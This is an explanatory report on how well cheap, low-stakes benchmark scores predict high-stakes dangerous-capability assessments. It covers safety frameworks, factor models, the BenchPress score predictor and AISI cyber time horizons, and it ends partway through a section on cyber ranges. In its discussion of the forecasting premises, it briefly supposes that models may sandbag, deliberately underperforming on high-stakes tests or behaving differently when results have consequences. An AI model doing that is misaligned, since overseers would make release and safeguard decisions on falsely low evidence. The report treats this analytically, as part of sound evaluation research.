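# How well low-stakes evaluations predict high-stakes capability assessments of AI systems

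## Low-stakes tests, high-stakes tests and the inference between them

Companies that build large AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, test them throughout training and again before release. Most of this testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems or a collection of real software bugs to repair. Engineers compare the score with the previous version's and carry on working. A few tests instead concern abilities that could contribute to mass harm, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. If a model does well enough on these tests, its developer may have to delay the release, add safeguards or stop training.

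These tests can take far more time and skilled labour than a benchmark. For example, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, describes trials in which novices work through a simulated weapons project, some with the model's help and some without. A developer that could forecast the outcome from its routine scores would save much of that work and be warned of dangerous capabilities during training.

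Developers commit to such tests largely in their own safety frameworks, which are public policies on severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count twelve companies that published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Most frameworks center on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes how developers compare evaluation results with these thresholds to determine whether a model has crossed one. The frameworks also have some legal force. Developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice that requires a framework. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling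 and colleagues add that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation.

### Stakes belong to the use of a test

A *low-stakes evaluation* is a test whose result triggers no safety, legal or release decision. A *high-stakes evaluation* is a test whose result bears on release, safeguards, a pause in training or regulation. Neither definition depends on the subject of the questions. For example, a virology quiz is low-stakes if a researcher runs it halfway through training to check that training is working properly and nobody will use the score to decide anything about safety.

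High-stakes test results have already changed what companies do. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that internal evaluations of Astra, then an unreleased model, could not rule out "critical" cyber ability, the highest level in the company's framework. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this preliminary evidence, along with a security incident, as grounds for more urgent work on safeguards during training. The developers did not claim in any of these cases to have proved that a model had the dangerous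 ability.

One could also divide tests by content, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, does in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. It distinguishes benchmarks, which usually test whether a model can perform certain tasks, from dangerous-capability evaluations, which should establish how much closer that performance brings a particular actor to a particular harm. This division is sensible for designing tests but less helpful for forecasting, because it leaves out one reason two results might diverge, which is that people, and possibly models, act differently when something depends on the outcome.

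The tests developers use also can't be sorted into low-stakes and high-stakes by their content. Among the benchmarks that feed into safety assessments, the Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench, a public set of software repair tasks, and WMDP, a public set of questions on knowledge relevant to building weapons or planning cyberattacks. Suppose a developer runs a public cyber benchmark every week during training, then cites the last score in the document that justifies release. The earlier runs are low-stakes and the last is high-stakes, even though the questions are the same, because the stakes depend on how the result is used. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies a similar idea from educational testing to machine learning, treating validity as a property of how a score is interpreted or used rather than of the test itself.

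The definitions of low and high stakes refer to the public's stakes, since the decisions they list are the ones that protect people outside the company. The developer's stakes can be quite different. If first place on a public leaderboard brings a developer several large customers, but no safeguard or release depends on the ranking, the leaderboard is a low-stakes evaluation even though the developer stands to gain a lot of money from it. The leaderboard may matter more to the developer than a safety test that it is sure the model will fail. A model could also have something like stakes, but only if it detects that a result has consequences and changes its behaviour because of them. Whether models do this is an empirical question, and the definitions do not assume that they do.

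### What the developer gains from each score

A high score on a routine benchmark helps a developer sell the model and shows its engineers that the training worked. A high score on a dangerous-capability test mostly brings obligations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It then needs strong security controls, and OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before deploying it externally. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Similarly, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as an acceptable risk for development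 and deployment, while a model that reaches one must first go through a round of mitigation and review.

The developer therefore has reason to want one score to be high and the other low. This is an inference from the consequences of each result, and it does not show that any company has skewed a score. Developers also have incentives in the other direction. The skills needed to find software vulnerabilities also help in fixing them, so a strong cyber result can have commercial value. A company that understates a danger risks a fine or a scandal. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may choose to send too many models for further assessment, since missing a capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

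Even so, when a developer is careless or under pressure, its incentives will tend to push routine scores too high and dangerous-capability scores too low. Anyone who compared the two would see a gap and might conclude that general ability carries over poorly into dangerous domains, when the gap came from how the company ran the tests.

### Cheap tests as a screen for expensive ones

Several frameworks already rest on the inference from cheap results to expensive ones. The plainest example is Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Microsoft first puts its most advanced models through a "leading indicator assessment", which consists of public-style benchmarks in six general abilities:

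- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long documents
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft regards these abilities as precursors to dangerous ones, not as dangerous in themselves. It runs the benchmarks during and after the first phase of training, after later refinement and before deployment, and repeats them at least every six months. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70 per cent on it, which leaves room to tell strong models apart. Any model that performs at the frontier level goes on to a "deeper capability assessment", with adversarial testing and a deliberate effort to bring out everything the model can do. Microsoft screens this way because, it says, general benchmarks provide "the most useful leading indicator of high-risk capabilities currently".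 It intends to move the screening towards direct tests of dangerous abilities as evaluations mature, which suggests that it sees the present arrangement as second best.

Other developers use different screening tests. OpenAI uses automated "Scalable Evaluations" of proxies for the dangerous ability, each with a pass mark set in advance, and keeps "Deep Dives" such as expert attacks and laboratory studies for cases that need more evidence. If the model reaches none of the pass marks, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is below the capability threshold and recommend no further action. For new versions of previously assessed models, Google uses general benchmarks, among other things, to judge whether ability has risen enough to require a new assessment. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the leaders, also begins with low-cost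 tests. The two-step design is not universal. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had separate sections on preliminary and comprehensive assessment, whereas Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on Risk Reports.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators in California and the EU, says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. The reasoning is that a model that fails an easier test would also fail a harder one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues nearly the reverse, that a success proves the model can do at least that much, but a failure is weak evidence of inability, because better tools or further training might have produced a success. OpenAI partly agrees,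 since it also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on ability. But a lower bound can rule out a capability only if the testers came near the model's full ability, and the disagreement is over whether anyone is in a position to claim that they did.

Once a mathematics benchmark is used to screen models for deeper assessment, that use is by definition no longer low-stakes. The developer wants a high score for the product page, but now also has a reason to prefer a low score on the same benchmark, to avoid the deeper assessment.

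### Ranking, score and threshold

*Predictive validity* is how accurately a score on one test forecasts a later or separate result that matters. Ordinary statistics covers only a small part of this. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what a benchmark score supports without further help: if the model has not trained on the questions, if the questions are independent draws from a single source, and if there are enough of them, then the average error on the test estimates the average error on new questions from the same source. Anything beyond that has the form

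*M(F) ∧ A → I*

where *M(F)* stands for the measured scores of a set of models, *I* for the conclusion one wants, and *A* for the extra assumptions that carry one to the other. A forecast about bioweapons from a score in general science sits almost wholly in *A*.

The conclusion *I* can also be a ranking of models, a model's actual score, or whether a model crosses a threshold, and some of these are harder to predict than others. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on a routine benchmark, and 5, 10 and 45 on a cyber test where a score of 40 would call for new safeguards. The routine benchmark predicts the ranking perfectly but the third model's score badly, since a straight line through the first two models' results gives 15 instead of 45. That forecast also wrongly places the third model below the threshold of 40. If the threshold were 90, the same forecast would correctly place the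 model below it.

Some decisions require only a ranking of models. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer clears a new model by showing that it is less capable than one the developer has already judged safe without safeguards. A model that improves on every earlier one can't be cleared this way, and the amount of forecast error that is acceptable then depends on how far the model is from the threshold. The Forum reasons that even a large measurement error would not matter far below the threshold. The forecast is weakest close to the threshold, where a developer most needs it, because a small gain on a benchmark there could mean real progress towards the dangerous capability.

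Most thresholds are not defined as scores, which makes it harder to predict whether a model will cross them. Microsoft defines its thresholds qualitatively. OpenAI sets its High threshold in biology at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, and a committee decides from all the evidence whether a model has reached it. Anyone forecasting from a routine score therefore has to predict both the result of the dangerous-capability test and how people will interpret it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often define thresholds with terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" and attach no measurable condition, so in some cases there is hardly a definite event to predict.

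### The four premises

With these distinctions in place, the inference can take an explicit form.

Premise 1 (same ability): The routine test and the high-stakes test draw on the same underlying ability, or on abilities that rise together.

Premise 2 (no distortion by rehearsal): The routine score reflects that ability, and is not the product of practice on the test.

Premise 3 (comparable setup): The tools, prompts, time and number of attempts that testers give the model are comparable in both tests.

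Premise 4 (equal effort): The model performs as well as it can in both.

Conclusion: The routine score forecasts the high-stakes result.

If the low-stakes and high-stakes tests don't draw on the same ability, the inference can err in either direction. A model may excel at mathematics and know nothing useful about laboratory work, so its developer pays for an in-depth assessment that finds little. Missing a dangerous ability is worse, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that two models can look alike on general tests while one of them has improved in a narrow field that matters for a weapon. The first step is therefore to check how closely benchmark scores correlate. Even a strong correlation would not be enough for a screen, because the precursor ability must also appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a common cause could make both appear together, in which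 case the precursor gives no warning.

Rehearsal can mean contamination, where the training data include test questions or answers, or training to the test task, where the developer trains the model on the same kind of task without the actual questions. Both can make the routine score overstate the model's ability, so the usual error is a false alarm. If some developers rehearse their models more than others, that also makes the ranking of models less reliable. Rehearsal can also make a new model look too weak, if the older model it is compared with was rehearsed. Suppose a safe older model scores 80 after heavy rehearsal, and a new model scores 75 without any rehearsal. The new model passes a relative assessment because its score is lower, although it may be more capable.

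Differences in setup, including elicitation and the harness, raise or lower scores. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task). The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and collects its answers. If elicitation is quick and basic in the low-stakes test but thorough in the high-stakes test, the forecast will be too low, and a model may cross a capability threshold unnoticed. If a developer uses its best harness for a benchmark it advertises and a hastily built one for the cyber test, the forecast will look too high, but the error is in the cyber result, which understates the model's ability. A shift that affected all models equally would preserve their ranking but still make predictions of scores and threshold crossings unreliable.

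Unequal effort matters most when a model does worse on the high-stakes test than it could, which is one form of sandbagging. The low-stakes score is then higher than the high-stakes score and may be the better measure of what the model can do. The release decision is less sound as a result, because it is based on the lower score.

A developer who sees a high routine score and a low cyber score cannot tell from the scores alone which premise has failed. The low cyber score can be correct if the model lacks the specific ability, or if practice on similar tasks inflated its routine score. But if the cyber test had a poor harness, or the model deliberately underperformed, the low score can hide a dangerous ability.

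## How well scores on one benchmark predict scores on another

Premise 1 (same ability) is easiest to check on ordinary benchmarks, because developers and leaderboards have published thousands of scores. If mathematics scores did not predict even coding scores, nobody could expect them to predict the result of a cyber assessment. Successful prediction between ordinary benchmarks is weaker evidence for the premise than failure would be against it, because these tests resemble one another much more than they resemble an assessment such as a simulated weapons project with novices.

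### The factor model

Psychologists noticed more than a century ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They describe this pattern with factor analysis, which also works for models and benchmarks. In its simplest form, it splits each score into three parts:

*score = benchmark average + loading × general ability + remainder*

A model's general ability is the number of standard deviations it is above or below the average model (a standard deviation measures how widely the models are spread). A benchmark's loading is the number of points that one standard deviation of ability adds to a model's score. The remainder is the effect of everything else, including special skills, practice on similar questions and luck. Suppose the average score on a benchmark is 60 and its loading is 9. A model one standard deviation above average should then score 69. If it scores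 74, its remainder is 5.

The model also explains how strongly two benchmarks correlate. Suppose general ability accounts for 80 per cent of the variance (the average squared distance of scores from their mean) on each benchmark, and the remaining variation on one is unrelated to that on the other. The correlation between the benchmarks is then √0.8 × √0.8 = 0.8, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

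Researchers have repeatedly found a *general capability factor*, a single dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. Other studies in Zhu's review found three or eight factors, partly because researchers use different rules for deciding how many to keep.

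If a single factor explains most of the variation in scores across a set of benchmarks, a model that does well on some of them will usually do well on the rest. Anything that raises all the scores together, such as a larger model or more training data, would produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that a single ability underlies them. A particular model's score can also be far from what the factor predicts. A developer could train one model heavily on finding software vulnerabilities and raise its cyber score by 30 points while hardly changing the factor's share of the variance across a hundred benchmarks. In a decision about that model, the gap between its actual and predicted scores may matter more than the factor.

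### Predicting missing scores with BenchPress

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) presents BenchPress, a method for predicting benchmark scores that nobody has measured or published. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built it at Microsoft Research from a table of public scores, with a row per model and a column per benchmark. They collected the scores from release announcements, technical reports and leaderboards, and kept one standard setting per model. They then dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3 per cent of the cells contain a score, because different developers report different benchmarks.

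BenchPress fills the empty cells in four steps:

1. It converts each percentage score *s* with the logit transform, log(*s* / (100 − *s*)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where scores bunch together. A rise from 50 to 60 becomes a step of 0.41, and a rise from 90 to 95 becomes a step of 0.75.
2. It rescales every benchmark to the same average and spread.
3. It fits a formula to the known scores: *overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂*. Here *a₁* and *a₂* are two numbers that describe the model, and *b₁* and *b₂* are two numbers that describe the benchmark.
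4. It uses the formula to predict the missing scores, and reverses the first two steps to turn the predictions back into ordinary points.

The two products in the third step are the "rank-2" part of the method. They let the method account for a model doing better on some kinds of benchmark than its overall level would suggest. The program solves for the models' values while holding the benchmarks' values fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats until the fit barely changes. A penalty on large values keeps the program from overfitting to a few scores.

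Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two dimensions because two gave the most accurate predictions of hidden scores. On the logit scale, this remained true when they removed the 17 newest models from the training data and predicted each of them separately. Two dimensions also account for over 90 per cent of the variance in the parts of the table with no gaps, but this is weaker evidence. The part with the most benchmarks (13) contains only six models, and six models can differ along at most five dimensions, however many benchmarks there are.

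The first dimension is a general capability factor, and all 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction. The second separates long-context and coding benchmarks from competition mathematics and web search, and may partly reflect how much developers trained their models for each kind of task. CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, lies near one end of the second dimension, so a general capability index alone would miss some of the differences between models' scores on it.

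To measure accuracy, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points when predicting the benchmark's average for every model. When they repeated the test in August 2026 with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.43 points.

They also removed every other benchmark in the same category as the target, such as all the other mathematics tests, and detected no loss of accuracy. This is encouraging for premise 1, because a developer forecasting a dangerous ability may have no earlier scores from that domain. The result would also be expected if the forecasts mostly reflect general capability.

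Predicting scores for a newly released model is harder, because the table has no data on it. For each of 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained BenchPress only on scores from models released earlier, then revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. With one known score, the median error was 9.20 points, hardly better than using the benchmark's average. It fell to 4.83 points with five known scores and 2.57 with ten.

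Part of that improvement comes from how the paper calculates the error, which counts the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 scores in the table and BenchPress is given ten of them, a third of the errors are automatically zero. The median of all 30 errors is then only about the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 hidden scores, so the typical error on a score the developer does not yet have must be larger than 2.57 points. The same problem affects the paper's claim that five well-chosen benchmarks predict a model's other scores to within 3.93 points. The researchers also chose those five benchmarks using the scores they were trying to predict.

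A median also gives little information about the worst errors. BenchPress therefore gives each forecast a 90 per cent prediction interval, a range that should contain the true score nine times out of ten. It bases these intervals on its errors on other hidden scores and on an estimate of how risky each forecast is. The estimated risk is higher when several prediction methods disagree, or when the table has few scores for similar models and benchmarks. This estimate helps identify the more accurate forecasts, as the median error was only 1.83 points among the fifth of forecasts with the lowest risk. But the 90 per cent rate is an average over many forecasts, and it depends on new cases resembling the old ones.

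The most capable new models may not resemble the old ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that BenchPress cannot reliably predict the scores of a model whose strengths and weaknesses have no close match in its data. They also think another method is better suited to predicting the scores of a model stronger than every model in the data. Developers most need a forecast for such a model, because the safety of its predecessor doesn't show that it is safe too.

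BenchPress preserves rankings fairly well. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differ by at least five points, it orders them correctly 92.1 per cent of the time. It is less accurate at the top, identifying about 72 per cent of the models in the best tenth on a typical benchmark. A screen that selects the strongest models for deeper assessment depends on this part of the ranking.

The scores also come from a mix of the models' developers and independent testers, who may have used different prompts, harnesses or amounts of reasoning. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the harness can move a score by more than five points, which is larger than BenchPress's median error, and that developers' own figures may be too optimistic. Their paper gives the share of scores that come from developers as roughly half in one place and four in five in another. They accept that BenchPress predicts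 the scores that would be publicly reported, which may differ from the results of a controlled test. If developers inflate their scores in similar ways, BenchPress can predict the inflated scores accurately.

### One factor or several

Zhu's data avoid some of these problems. They come from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests all the models with the same harness. Zhu copied the leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and selected twelve benchmarks, four of which are "economic" tests of professional work or tasks with several steps and tools. Of the configurations listed, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, 96 had complete scores. Zhu then tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability.

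The structural test is used to find factors, which are groups of benchmarks whose scores vary together. It compares the strength of each factor in the real scores with the strength expected by chance in random data of the same size. The first factor had a strength of 9.53, above the chance level of 1.79. The second had a strength of 0.91, below its chance level of 1.57. By this test, there is only one factor, and the economic benchmarks do not form a separate one.

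To test prediction, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first with a simple average and then with three factors. The average explained 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81 per cent. The three factors reduced the squared error by about a sixth, or 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. Two, four or five factors also beat the average. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the factors, but these methods were less accurate overall.

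The two results are compatible. A second factor must be stronger than chance to pass the structural test, which is difficult with only 96 configurations. A weaker pattern can fail that test and still improve predictions slightly. The predictive test is more relevant to forecasting, and it suggests that a general average provides most of the predictive power, while a fuller profile of a model's scores adds a little.

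Even this test was easier than the forecast a developer needs, because Zhu hid only one of the four economic benchmarks at a time and kept the other three among the predictors. A developer with no previous cyber results would have to predict the first one entirely from other kinds of tests. Zhu did not try hiding all four economic benchmarks at once, which would be the equivalent test.

### Release date as a common cause

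Newer models are usually larger than older ones, and developers train them on better data with better methods, so they tend to do better at nearly everything. Two abilities can correlate strongly even if neither depends on the other, because both improve from one year to the next.

Release date explains about half of the variation in Zhu's first factor (R² = 0.505). A model's timing and scale, without any benchmark scores, explained 46 per cent of the variance in the hidden economic scores. To remove the effect of date, Zhu fitted a straight-line trend over time to each benchmark and repeated the factor analysis on the differences from the trend. The first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. (Both figures come from an analysis with three factors, since a single factor would account for all the common variance by definition.) This fall is very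 uncertain, with an interval running from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines whether tests measure the abilities they are supposed to measure. Using scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, Kearns finds a dominant factor that appears to largely reflect model size. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between Kearns's tests from 0.64 to 0.48, so scores were still substantially correlated among models of equal size.

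Kearns's statistical model assumes that an AI system's size affects its abilities, and that its abilities affect its scores, which include some measurement error. It predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an alternative based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a system's performance to its size and training. This is a reason to separate size from ability even if the only goal is prediction.

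One benchmark score can predict another because both have a common cause, even if the abilities they measure have little to do with each other. For example, mathematics and cyber scores may both rise when a developer trains a larger model on more of the same data. The forecast fails when the developer changes one ability on its own. If the developer removes biology papers from the training data, the biology score may fall while the average score across general benchmarks stays high. If it adds a large set of cyber exercises, a forecast based on that average would underestimate the model's cyber ability.

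Zhu cautions against treating the date effect as noise, since later models really have improved. But the effect makes correlations across many years a poor guide to comparisons between models released in the same month. Release date can't explain differences between those models' scores, so any forecast must rely on the correlation that remains after controlling for release date.

### Models of similar ability

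Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared about fifteen benchmarks by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests order the same models. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. The small gap between categories supports the idea of a general factor, and Epoch uses it to justify its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, partly because it is calculated from their scores.

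Epoch warns that correlations between benchmark scores depend on which models one compares. METR's time-horizon measurements, which estimate the length of tasks a model can complete, range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, whose order is less obvious.

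Statisticians call this *range restriction*. If *r* is the correlation across all models, and *u* is the spread of a narrower group's routine scores as a fraction of the full spread, the correlation within the narrower group is

*r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)*

Suppose the correlation between a routine benchmark and a cyber test is 0.8 across all models. A developer is interested only in the leading models, whose routine scores have 30 per cent of the spread found across all models. The top of the formula is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the bottom is √(1 − 0.64 + 0.0576), or about 0.65. The correlation among the leading models is about 0.37, even though the relationship between the two tests has not changed.

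The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that results scatter around it equally everywhere. It is meant for ordinary correlations, so it doesn't directly apply to Epoch's rank correlations, but a narrower range of models tends to lower those too.

Forecast error may be more informative than the correlation. If the cyber scores of all models have a standard deviation of 1, a developer without the routine benchmark could only guess the average, with a typical error of 1. The benchmark reduces this error to 0.6. Among the leading models, the error with the benchmark is still 0.6, but guessing the group's average gives an error of just 0.65. The forecast is as accurate for these models as for all models, but it adds almost nothing to knowing that a model is a leading one.

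A routine benchmark that is good at distinguishing this year's models from those of three years ago can still be poor at distinguishing this year's models from one another. This weakness matters most when some leading models are above a threshold and others are below it.

### Tests that do not follow the general factor

Some benchmarks fit the general pattern much less well than others. In BenchPress's table, a suite of safety tests was the hardest to predict from a single other benchmark. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined this difference in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They started with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, then excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. They grouped the remaining 48 by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. If the benchmarks measure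 those concepts, scores should agree more closely within a group than between groups.

Model rankings correlated about as strongly between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks as within each group. This supports the idea that a general factor influences both kinds of score, but it also means a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark may be little evidence of reasoning ability in particular.

Safety benchmarks with the same label, by contrast, often agreed weakly, and some correlations were negative. For instance, models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones, because they refused more of both. These results are not direct evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities. Refusal tests measure what a model is willing to do, which need not consistently rise or fall with its ability. Dangerous-capability tests try to measure what a model can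 do, which should follow general capability more closely.

Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Two multiple-choice tests may therefore agree partly because both are multiple-choice. This is worrying for forecasts of dangerous abilities, because that part of the agreement would disappear if a developer used a virology quiz to forecast the results of hands-on laboratory work.

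Knowledge tests can predict performance on some practical work. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) combined scores on two academic knowledge benchmarks and compared them with success on multi-step customer-service tasks that required tools. The rank correlation across 20 models was 0.60. This is useful evidence of transfer, but a model's rank on one measure can still differ considerably from its rank on the other.

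The evidence that one score predicts another is weaker for commonsense reasoning. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open models on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and on eight further tasks that should need the same kind of everyday understanding. Scores on one benchmark, WinoGrande, had a correlation of 0.88 with scores on a task about characters' false beliefs. But strong positive correlations were mostly limited to that task and one about physical events, and some correlations with a task about implied meaning were negative. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places. Cleaned-up versions of the benchmarks did not predict task scores any better.

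When Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, model family and scores on other kinds of benchmark, no correlation remained statistically significant. Commonsense scores may still add some information, because 23 models provide little data for so many adjustments and some of the tasks were short. On a task with 31 questions, luck alone typically moves a model's score by about nine points, which weakens any correlation. The commonsense scores also improved predictions for unfamiliar model families on the two tasks with the strongest results. A benchmark's subject was a poor guide to which tasks it would predict, since scores on benchmarks and tasks from the same domain agreed no more closely than scores from different domains.

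A correlation based on only a few models can also greatly overstate how well one benchmark predicts another. Wang and colleagues studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and decides whether they are unsafe. They compared each model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with the share of harmless records it judged to be harmless. The correlation was 0.85 across their first nine models but only 0.16 across 20.

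The scoring method also affects the correlation. When Wang and colleagues used a measure of R-Judge performance that gave equal weight to harmless and unsafe records, its correlation with MMLU was 0.71 across the same 20 models. MMLU scores predicted how well a model distinguished the two kinds of record overall, but hardly predicted how often it raised a false alarm. Their value for forecasting therefore depends on which of these two results a release decision would use.

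The researchers also compared R-Judge with AgentHarm, which tests whether models carry out harmful tasks. Across seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between the two, but across 18 models it was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or higher, or −0.5 or lower. A developer that has run an expensive assessment on only seven models could easily find a strong correlation with a routine benchmark even if the two are unrelated.

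## How well routine scores predict results in cyber, biology and AI research

Few models have gone through the expensive tests that bear on decisions about release and safeguards, so the evidence on how well routine scores predict those results consists of a handful of comparisons. In cyber, the comparison is between a model's score on a general index and its results in simulated attacks run by a government institute. In biology, it is between written tests and what novices manage to do in a laboratory. In AI research, it is between a general index and the length of the software tasks a model can finish. Each of these outcomes might inform a decision to release a model or hold it back, though none is itself such a decision.

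### Cyber: near one trend and far above another

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a set of cyber tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. To estimate how long a human expert would need for each task, AISI timed experts on more than a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to calculate a time horizon, which here means the length of task at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

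In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. AISI could not yet tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

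The jump in cyber ability seems to have been much less visible in a general index. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and sceptic of language models, wrote that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" on Epoch's Capabilities Index. He was arguing that the model's strength in software did not extend to everything else. His evidence is a graph by another commentator, Ramez Naam, and he gives no index value for the model, so the comparison is loose. If it is right, a developer who looked only at the index would have greatly underestimated the model's advance in cyber.

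The obvious explanation is that cyber ability rose faster than general ability, which would be a failure of premise 1 (same ability), but part of the contrast may come from the units. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index and estimates how its values relate to time horizons on software tasks. On the paper's original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and each extra unit multiplied the expected horizon by about 40. A model 0.2 units above trend would be four or five months ahead, a gap that is easy to overlook on a chart where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, but its expected horizon would be about twice the trend value. A model can therefore be "not far off trend" on the index and well above trend in hours, even if the two measures agree perfectly. The conversion comes from software tasks, so the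 multiplier for cyber may differ.

METR's software results provide a rough check on the first explanation. AISI used them to calculate that the 80 per cent horizon for software had been doubling every 4.2 months, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The model was evidently close to the software trend, which suggests that its cyber ability did jump by more than its software ability. This is weak evidence, because adding one model can only shift a fitted trend a little.

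A precise comparison is impossible because the cyber suite has too few difficult tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. AISI considers this limit low but keeps it so that results remain comparable over time. GPT-5.5 always completed five of the six, and completed the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

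A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Saturation is familiar in routine benchmarks, but in a dangerous-capability test it also removes the differences between models that routine scores are supposed to predict. Two models of very different ability can both score 100 per cent, which lowers the test's correlation with any routine benchmark, even one that measures ability accurately. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a certain level, but not by how much.

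Marcus objects that METR's best-known chart uses a success threshold of only 50 per cent, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80 or 95 per cent. That is a fair criticism of the chart, but the leading models reached the ceiling of AISI's cyber suite even with a threshold of 80 per cent.

### From single tasks to a whole attack

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a long sequence of actions without help. These tests are closer to real attacks, which also require many successes in a row, but the networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them.

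Someone who had read only the results on shorter cyber tasks would probably have expected the same generation of models to do better on the ranges. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes the first systems able to complete an expert-level cyber task. On one range, however, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom completed the other two.

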